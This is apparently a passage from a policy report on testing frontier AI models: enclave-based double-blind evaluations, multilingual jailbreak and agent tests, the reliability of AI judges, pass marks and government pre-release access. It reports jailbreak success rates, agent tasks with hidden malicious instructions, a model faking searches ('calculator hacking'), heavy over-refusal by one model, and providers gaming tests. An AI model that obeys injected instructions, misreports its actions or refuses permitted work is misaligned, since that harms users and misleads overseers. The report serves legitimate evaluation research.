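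Secret questions avoid that problem, but normally the tester has to send them to the provider's computers, where the provider might be able to read them, or the provider has to hand over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, that required neither. The pilot ran the model on the questions inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither side can inspect. Cryptographic checks let each side confirm that the enclave was protecting its material.

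The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. OpenMined had tried a similar arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI, but only with a public model and public questions.

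The enclave is an improvement for governments that want to test for weapons or cyber risks without revealing what they know, but the model can still detect a test from the questions. Google can't study a dangerous answer and fix its cause unless the testers share it. The enclave also doesn't determine who picks the testers, how long they get, or whether a bad result delays a release.

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of evaluation science and the field's independence. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach would produce meaningful oversight.

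Companies have promised to let evaluators see more of their operations. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that this alone doesn't make the results useful. For example, METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its October assessment, yet much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Access is more likely to produce evidence if the evaluator decides beforehand what result would count as a failure and is free to publish that result.

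Auditors could also examine the wrong risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 concerned the automation of AI research, so it can't reassure a parent whose child talks to Claude about self-harm. An audit requirement would need to name consumer harms.

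A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the provider, which would stop providers from picking their own auditors. The regulator would still have to find enough qualified auditors.

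## Testing in the languages people use

A provider that tests its safeguards only in English learns little about how well they protect a teenager in Nairobi who writes in Kiswahili. Companies do most of their safety training in English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading American developers. Most public safety tests that go beyond English cover only 10 to 20 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

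### The Network's ten-language test

In the months before February 2025, the Network measured the problem in a joint exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. Nine bodies took part, one from every current member of the Network except the United States.

Singapore's institute ran the tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: invasion of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property violations, and jailbreaks. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using both machine and human translation, and native speakers checked the results. An AI judge (a language model used to grade another model's answers) then assessed every answer. Human annotators also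 graded the answers, and their verdict counted when the two disagreed.

The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of answers judged safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the report does not show which model had which score. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text to train on, did slightly worse than English. In French the average difference was about one percentage point.

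The models performed worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only around 50% of the time. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Attacks on the other model succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Korea's team found 127 attacks that worked in only one of the two languages it tested, 98 of them only in Korean.

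English was not always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and about 14 below for the other. The models often warned English speakers that a request was improper and then helped anyway.

The averages also hide large differences between models. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so a bank in Nairobi could protect its customers more by choosing the better model than by waiting for Kiswahili safeguards to improve in general. A pass can also hide differences in quality. When a prompt suggested denying girls an education, the annotators had to count as acceptable both the English answer, which condemned the idea, and the Farsi answer, which noted that girls could benefit from schooling and disagreed only mildly.

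These results are better evidence about how to test than about today's models. Both models date from 2024. The figures come from a single run in each language, although some early repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results. Farsi, Telugu and Cantonese each had one annotator. Korean had four, who disagreed significantly in several cases and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

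### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, which makes it tempting to do without annotators. In the Network's exercise, its reliability depended heavily on the language:

| Language | How often the judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

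It also matters which way the judge errs. Japan's team published its counts for 400 answers from each model, leaving out the jailbreaks:

| | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, how many the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptability rate according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |
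| Acceptability rate according to humans | 79.8% | 92.5% |

All of the judge's mistakes about acceptability made the models look safer than they were. It missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. A provider that checked only the answers the judge rejected would have found no errors. The judge passed 359 of the first model's answers, and 40 of those, or 11%, were unacceptable. An annotator who read a random 100 of the 359 would have seen about 11 unacceptable answers, more than enough to reveal the problem.

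The judge's most common mistake was to accept a harmful answer because it contained a warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

Judges can also be too strict. Kenya's annotators accepted some Kiswahili answers that the judge had rejected. In Farsi, the judge rejected a story about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but it accepted the English version. The hero had an Afghan name in the Farsi version and a Western name in the English one.

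Newer judges seem better. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 300 of GPT-5.2's verdicts across ten languages and agreed with the model on whether an answer was safe in 93% to 97% of cases. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the checkers used Google Translate for the other foreign languages, so they may have missed subtler failures.

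A judge that works well in English still needs to be checked separately in each other language. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, compared 2,024 possible panels of three AI judges for *ROK-FORTRESS*, a test in English and Korean. They scored each panel from 0 to 1 on how well it found harmful content without raising false alarms. The panel that did best on the original English prompts scored 0.88 on them but only 0.75 on prompts adapted for Korea. The team chose a mix of Korean, American and Chinese models that did reasonably well on every version. The Network has since published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

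### Why translation is not enough

A correctly translated prompt can still test for the wrong behaviour. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in the poem expired at the start of 2016, so helping would not have been wrong there. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035. Annotators therefore need to know which country's law applies before they grade an answer.

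One English test prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds far more innocent. If the model helps in Malay and refuses in English, the cause may be the translator's choice of verb rather than a weak safeguard.

Models also get credit for answers that are safe only because they make no sense. Many of the Telugu answers were harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. Canada's annotator was surprised that the models hardly ever gave "I don't understand" as an answer, since it would have been the right one for most of the prompts. One model replied to over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, which is no use to someone who reads only Telugu.

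### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The best recent models seem to have closed it for straightforward harmful requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety in English with their average across four languages, English included. Taking English out of that average gives the scores in the last column here, where 1 is the safest:

| Model | English | The other three languages |
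|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Perfect scores suggest that the test is too easy for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a harder test might still show a gap. Several cheaper or older models show a clear gap, and businesses use such models widely because they cost less.

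Some models are now less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are, and 22 were least safe in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek tested. Jailbreaks of Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension explained very little of this. GPT models, however, often still did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The team gave each configuration each prompt ten times and found that answers varied more in languages with less training text. A single run is therefore least reliable in these languages, which testers already know little about.

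Lee and colleagues also found lower scores for harm in Korean than in English, by about 10 percentage points on average. But their experts had refined the prompts against American models, mostly in English, and translation may have made the prompts less effective. When the team made the same requests plainly, five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five open-weight models complied 6 points more often. Some models also refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean, which makes them less useful to Korean users as well as safer.

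The evidence is more worrying for African languages, though much of it comes from older or smaller models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101 looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but mainly because it understood so little Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about equally well in both. Safety filters can also be weaker in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tested filters in these languages, found that every family of filter it compared scored highest in English, and warns that English results overstate the protection that speakers of other languages get.

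So the gap has narrowed for the strongest models in widely used languages, but a provider can't assume it has closed for a particular model in Kiswahili or Telugu. None of these studies repeated the Network's test, and newer models have overtaken the best ones they covered.

### The joint test of AI agents

The Network's third joint exercise tested agents because a misunderstanding of Kiswahili that might lead a chatbot to give a bad answer could lead an agent to send money to the wrong person. Members published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

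Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in detail in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The same nine bodies took part. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, an innocent user's request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, or left out something important, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

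The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are lower than those for chatbots partly because the test was harder to pass. An agent failed if it carried out any part of a criminal task, refused a harmless one, or could not complete a harmless one. In English, the agent failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't complete them. A single pass rate therefore combines unsafe behavior with inability to do the task, and the testers recommend reporting each type of task separately.

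The smaller agent scored 8 points higher at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. Canada's team found that both agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, so they often started on something harmful and failed to finish it, but neither agent was more careful. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A regulator who approved an agent based on such a result would need to test it again after every upgrade.

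AI judges also did worse than they had with chatbots. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili were generally the hardest. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, both judges classified the request as harmless. Some judges also passed agents that began a fraud and then stopped to ask a question, so testers have to grade each step as well.

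Human annotators needed clearer rules too. They disagreed, for example, about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The testers advise settling such cases before grading starts. They had to translate parts of the tools as well as the tasks, and if a name changed in one but not the other, the tool could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

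Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks, using two open-weight models and 119 hacking puzzles. In the easier set of 79, one model solved 39 puzzles on only some of its ten attempts, and the other did so on 45, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to what they could do. Faults in the test environment also made the models look less capable. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Testers need to confirm that a task is possible before they treat failure as reassuring.

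### A procedure for new languages

Suppose a provider wants to launch a chatbot in Kenya that can also make payments. It could prepare for the launch in four steps.

**Choosing the languages.** The provider should start with how its customers write, which in Nairobi means English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a slang that mixes the two. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full coverage for the most important languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Kenya's smaller languages, such as Dholuo, might go in the second tier. The provider should not choose by number of speakers alone, because people who live far from a doctor may rely most on a chatbot's medical advice. Jailbreak tests need to cover more languages than the product officially supports, since an attacker can use any language the model can handle.

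**Writing local prompts.** Other countries could copy the steps that Lee and colleagues' translators followed. The translators marked everything tied to a place, such as agencies and laws, translated the prompt, replaced those details with local equivalents, and translated the result back into English to check that the meaning had not changed. The provider should also ask Kenyans to write some prompts from scratch, because a translated test will not include frauds that exist only on Kenyan mobile-money services. It should pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject to catch needless refusals. Someone who knows Kenyan law should then check what counts as a good answer.

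**Recruiting annotators.** At least two people should grade each serious case, and a third should settle disagreements. Annotators should live where the users live, because the Cantonese test showed that speaking the language isn't enough. Someone with experience of a Kenyan helpline should grade the self-harm cases. Export controls and secrecy may limit who can see prompts about weapons and cyberattacks, so the provider may need help from a government institute. Annotators should not see the model's name or the AI judge's verdict. Some in the Network's ten-language test could see both, which may have influenced them. Annotators also need a separate label for answers that show the model did not understand the prompt.

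The Forum recommends publishing results for each language but gives no rule for holding a feature back. A sensible rule would be to withhold a feature in any language where nobody has tested it, where annotators find serious failures, or where the model often misinterprets users. The provider should decide separately for each feature. If the chatbot explains algebra well in Kiswahili but sometimes misinterprets instructions about money, the provider can launch it in Kiswahili without payments. In a language it handles badly, the chatbot should tell users so in that language and still give a local helpline number to anyone who seems to be in danger.

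Withholding support for smaller languages gives their speakers a worse service, and some will turn to another chatbot that nobody has tested in their language either. The provider should therefore withhold as little as it can and set a date for testing again. Removing a language from the menu doesn't stop attackers, because the model still understands it. Before release, the provider has to fix the model or its filters so that attackers can't exploit the weakness in that language.

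## Setting a pass mark

Once a provider has test results in English and Kiswahili, it has to decide whether they are good enough. A pass mark of 90% may be strict or lax, depending on the harm, the number of prompts and the accuracy of the grading.

### Five kinds of pass mark

| Pass mark | What the model has to do | Harms it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Give a set share of acceptable answers | Those that graders can judge one answer at a time, such as help with fraud | The number can be arbitrary |
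| No worse than the previous model | Match or beat its predecessor on the same test | Everyday harms with established tests, such as bad medical advice | A poor predecessor makes it easy |
| No worse than English | Do as well in every language as in English | Those where protection should not depend on language, such as self-harm | A poor English result makes it easy |
| Capability limit | Stay below a defined ability, or have stronger safeguards | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Testers may miss the ability |
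| Written argument | Persuade a reviewer that the remaining risk is acceptable | Loss of human control, and new risks without good tests | Good writing can hide thin evidence |

A fixed rate is the easiest pass mark to check, and China's 90% is one example. The industry consortium MLCommons set a much stricter rate for its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (2025) gives a system the top grade only if at most 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's safety policy, a rate systems were not achieving at the time. Whether 0.1% is strict enough depends on how often people make dangerous requests and how much harm the answers could do. If a model receives a billion prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a 0.1% failure rate on those prompts means 1,000 bad answers a day. A country might tolerate that many if they were tips on software piracy, but not if they explained how to groom children.

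Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids choosing a number, but the result can depend on which parts of the product testers include. In tests without the app's instructions, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 97.09% for Mythos 5, so Fable 5.1 would have failed. On claude.ai, it practically tied with Fable 5, scoring 99.53% to Fable 5's 99.54%.

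Such comparisons can also let standards slip. If each release may score one point below the last because the difference is within the margin of error, scores can fall five points over five releases. Comparing each model with the best earlier one prevents this. The provider also has to rerun the old model on the current test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and data change over time.

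A rule that a model may not be less safe in any language than in English protects speakers of other languages only if the model is safe in English. Grok would pass easily in Bengali because jailbreaks worked on it more often in English than in Bengali. A provider could also pass by making its model's English answers less safe, so the standard also needs a fixed minimum.

A capability limit works differently, because a model that crosses it may still pass. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets. GPT-6 Astra reached this level, and OpenAI still released it in September 2026, with stronger safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI therefore used the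 limit to decide which protections the model needed, and release depended on whether those protections were good enough.

One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Under this wording, a new model may not count as critical if a rival's model already gives the same help, so every company can point to another's model to avoid the critical level.

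Sometimes a provider can only argue in writing that its model is safe, because nobody can measure how often a model escapes human control in normal use and set a limit such as 0.1%. But a written argument is hard to reject if the provider hasn't said what would prove it wrong. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A regulator could require the provider to name, before testing, the results that would disprove its argument.

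### How many prompts are enough

A different set of prompts would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to measure this uncertainty when they compare models. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of acceptable answers and *n* is the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a result of 90%, the margin is about 1.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 88.1% and 91.9%. With 100 prompts and a result of 85%, the margin is about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

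Vij and colleagues used only 100 prompts for three of the five harms in the Network's ten-language test. If a model scored 85% in English and 80% in Malay on one of those harms, the gap could easily be noise. The margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 10 points if the samples are independent, and smaller if both languages use the same prompts and the model tends to fail on the same ones. A gap of 31 points, the largest between the two models in Kiswahili, is too big to dismiss as noise.

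Anthropic's results include both kinds of gap. The drop from 97.09% to 94.67% is well outside the margins, which are under one point. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately 84% of the time without the app's instructions, and Mythos 5 did so 89% of the time. The margins for these two results are 6 and 5 points, so Fable 5.1, the newer model, may not be worse.

A standard therefore has to specify whether a model passes when its score leaves doubt about its true rate. If a model passes whenever it scores 90% or more, one whose true rate is slightly below 90% will sometimes pass by chance. If the provider has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the model needs to score about 92% on 1,000 prompts or 96% on 100. The stricter rule is better for serious harms, and it also gives providers a reason to test on more prompts.

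### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.03%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000. (This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.) At a billion prompts a day, a 0.03% failure rate means 300,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million with 95% confidence, a provider would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

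These sums work only if the tests resemble real use. Providers often choose prompts because earlier models failed on them, which makes failures look more common than they are. OpenAI says the error rates in its hardest tests do not represent average traffic.

Hard prompts can be a poor guide to whether a new model is better than the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared them with a more realistic method at OpenAI. The team took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often each harm would occur, then checked the forecast after release. For harms whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. With hard prompts, the figure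 was 54%, barely better than chance. A "no worse than the previous model" rule would therefore be more useful if it were based on simulated conversations.

The method has limits. It underestimated one fault in GPT-5.4, called calculator hacking, by a factor of 21. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues also point out that a disaster occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Only the provider has the best data. When they used WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is still better than chance, and a regulator could use this approach without seeing anyone's private chats.

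*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict failures before they occurred. The team estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. The risk from the worst prompts followed a regular pattern as the number of prompts grew, so the team could extrapolate to many more prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A provider could use such forecasts as a warning to fix a weakness, but they are too imprecise to certify that a model stays below a limit. They also can't cover a new kind of attack that the prompts don't resemble.

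For biological weapons, a model should not pass solely because it had no failures in 10,000 tests. A capability limit is safer because it is set on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's refusals.

### Allowing for a faulty judge

More prompts don't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a judge disagrees with human annotators on 18.9% of answers, as the Network's judge did in Japanese, and reports that 85% of answers are acceptable:

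- If every disagreement is a bad answer that the judge accepted, the human rate is 85 − 18.9 = 66.1%.
- If the judge wrongly rejected as many good answers as possible, all 15% of its rejections were mistakes. The other 3.9% of disagreements must then be bad answers that it accepted, so the human rate is 85 + 15 − 3.9 = 96.1%.

The same report could describe a model that clearly fails a 90% mark or one that clearly passes it. A standard should therefore require separate figures for how often the judge accepts bad answers and how often it rejects good ones.

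Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the score with a sample that people have also graded. The corrected rate is:

(reported rate + share of bad answers caught − 1) ÷ (share of bad answers caught + share of good answers accepted − 1)

For one model in Japan's part of the test, the judge accepted every good answer but caught only 51% of the bad ones. If the same judge accepted 90% of a new batch of that model's answers, the corrected share of good answers would be (0.90 + 0.51 − 1) ÷ (0.51 + 1 − 1), or about 80%. The judge would have rejected 10% of the batch, but because it catches only about half of the bad answers, it would probably have missed another 10%.

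Because the correction is based on only 81 bad answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 84%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected scores can become unstable when people have graded only a few answers, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor judge. If the corrected range includes the pass mark, people should grade more answers before anyone declares a pass.

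Unlike Japan, which used a lenient judge, MLCommons used a jury of several models designed to miss as few bad answers as possible, even if it rejected more good ones. This strictness is sensible for safety, but the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade.

### The average or the worst group

An average can hide a failure that affects only some users. Take two imaginary chatbots and a pass mark of 90%:

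| Group | Share of test prompts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults writing in English | 60% | 97% | 91% |
| Adults writing in Kiswahili | 30% | 93% | 90% |
| Teenagers | 10% | 55% | 90% |
| **Average** | | **91.6%** | **90.6%** |

Both A and B pass a rule based on the average, and A ranks higher, although it gives teenagers a bad answer almost half the time. Only B passes a rule based on the group with the worst results, but it gives more bad answers in total. For spam or piracy, the total may matter more. For self-harm, a product that fails nearly half of its teenage users should not be sold to them, however well it answers adults.

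Worst-group rules also need much larger samples. A model whose true rate is 92% in each of ten languages has about an 86% chance of scoring below 90% in at least one of them when tested on 100 prompts per language. With 1,000 prompts per language, the chance falls to about 10%. A regulator that wants this rule has to pay for the extra prompts and annotators, or make providers pay.

The rule also covers only the groups that someone tested. Anthropic's 94.67% is an average over seven languages, none of which is Kiswahili. The Frontier Model Forum noted that most multilingual benchmarks cover no more than 20 languages. The worst group may well be one that nobody has measured. A good compromise is to require 90% on average and, say, 85% in every group, and to list the untested groups next to the result.

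A pass mark should also require consistency. Google DeepMind's new benchmark of simple questions gives credit only if a model repeatedly gets all four versions of a question right. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.6% under this stricter rule (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A test for self-harm should use a similar rule, because a suicidal teenager may phrase the same thought in different ways.

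### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A nurse may ask what dose of a drug is fatal to avoid giving it, and a parent may ask how groomers approach children. If a chatbot gets 10 million harmless health questions a day and refuses 5% of them, it leaves half a million unanswered. Some of the people who asked them will guess instead, or ask a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

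Safer answers don't always require many more refusals. On claude.ai, the app's instructions helped cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses from 5.3% to 0.5% of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34%. But Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters that customers encounter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI tried the earlier Fable 5, the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions and, in another test, about 35% of long agent tasks.

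A pass mark should therefore include a maximum rate of needless refusals in the finished product, as China's standard does for the model. The maximum should vary with the harm. Blocking many innocent questions about dangerous pathogens may be justified if it stops one attack. For self-harm the maximum should be very low, because a refusal can hurt someone who is asking for help.

### Stopping providers from gaming the test

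When a pass mark decides whether a product can go on sale, providers have a reason to train for the test. The judge that grades the answers has to be kept secret as well as the questions, because a provider that knows the judge can use it to filter the model's answers and get a perfect score without making the model perfectly safe. MLCommons keeps its judge secret for this reason. It also discourages providers from tuning a model to refuse the tested topics, and it can ban providers that break its rules. A provider that advertises a grade has to sell the same weights, instructions and safety features that it submitted for testing.

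Secrecy makes it harder for a provider to challenge an unfair question, so regulators could publish some examples and keep the rest private. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the 544 questions in its benchmark. Regulators also need to replace questions regularly and include deliberate attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which a buyer who sees only the grade would not know.

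### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

So far, companies have mostly set their own pass marks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, they promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They know their models best, but they also earn money from releasing them, and other people bear much of the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should help solve it.

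Countries can have good reasons to choose different marks. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 1,000. A French regulator might reject it because most patients can see a doctor instead. In a part of Kenya where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, the same chatbot might save more people than it hurts. Kenyan authorities should decide whether to allow it, after hearing from patients and health workers. If the provider decides, it can excuse selling a worse product there by calling it "good enough for Kenya".

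Governments, including those of countries with no frontier companies, need to set pass marks together for harms that cross borders, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. For harms that stay within one country, governments can share the measurements and choose their own marks. Each government should then publish the number of failures it expects its mark to allow, because voters can judge "about 200 dangerous answers a day" more easily than "99.9% safe".

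## Giving several governments access to an unreleased model

A government that wants to apply its own pass mark has to test the model itself or rely on someone else's results. China tests chatbots before they launch, and the EU can demand access by law, but most governments get access to an unreleased model only if its provider lets them.

### What testers need and what each side fears

Testers need enough time with the model. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, while the American framework for testing hacking ability allows up to 30 days. Even a month is too short to recruit volunteers and run an uplift trial, so a government should have its tests ready before the model arrives.

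Testers also need the model both with and without its safeguards, and help from the provider's engineers. If they connect the model's tools wrongly and nobody notices, they will underestimate its capabilities.

A government's question about a pathogen can reveal what it knows about making the pathogen, so officials don't want the provider to keep a copy of the question. The provider doesn't want its trade secrets or the model's weights to reach a rival. A secure enclave, like the one in Google DeepMind's pilot, could protect both sides' secrets, but that pilot used only a small model.

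Technology can't settle the other fears. A provider may worry about delay, or about an accident like the one at AISI in July. It may also worry that a government will use the model instead of just testing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, was using Mythos while Anthropic was withholding it from the public, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*. Governments fear that providers will invite only lenient testers. They also fear getting late access to a model that is good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can repair their own systems first.

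### The American and British agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing by the American centre in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre, then still called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

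McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, describes how Microsoft's agreements with the American centre and AISI differ. The American work focuses on better ways to attack models in tests, with shared datasets and benchmarks. The British work covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how AI behaves in sensitive conversations with users, so it is more relevant to cases such as a teenager hinting at suicide.

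AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, but until September 2026 it usually got it. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic worked with the US government, AISI and private organisations to attack the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Two governments can therefore examine the same unreleased model without delaying its launch, at least when they are close allies.

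### The American framework for testing hacking ability

In May 2026 the Trump administration was discussing compulsory government review of new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. President Trump was due to sign a broad order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, gives this account). On 2 June he signed a narrower order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets out a voluntary process:

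1. Government agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

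The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. It also requires protection for developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order doesn't mention foreign governments. If American officials treat AISI as a trusted partner, Britain has to wait for the American tests to finish.

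The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Secret test questions are reasonable, but a secret procedure is harder to justify because allies can't tell when they will get access or whom to ask.

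The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. People familiar with a meeting on 4 August said that the government planned to review only closed models, whose weights the developers don't release (GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*). Closed models are generally the most capable, which is a good reason to start with them. But a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be seriously dangerous, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore even more important for an open-weight model that can do comparable damage.

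### The Mythos models, date by date

The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos models tested all of these arrangements within eight months.

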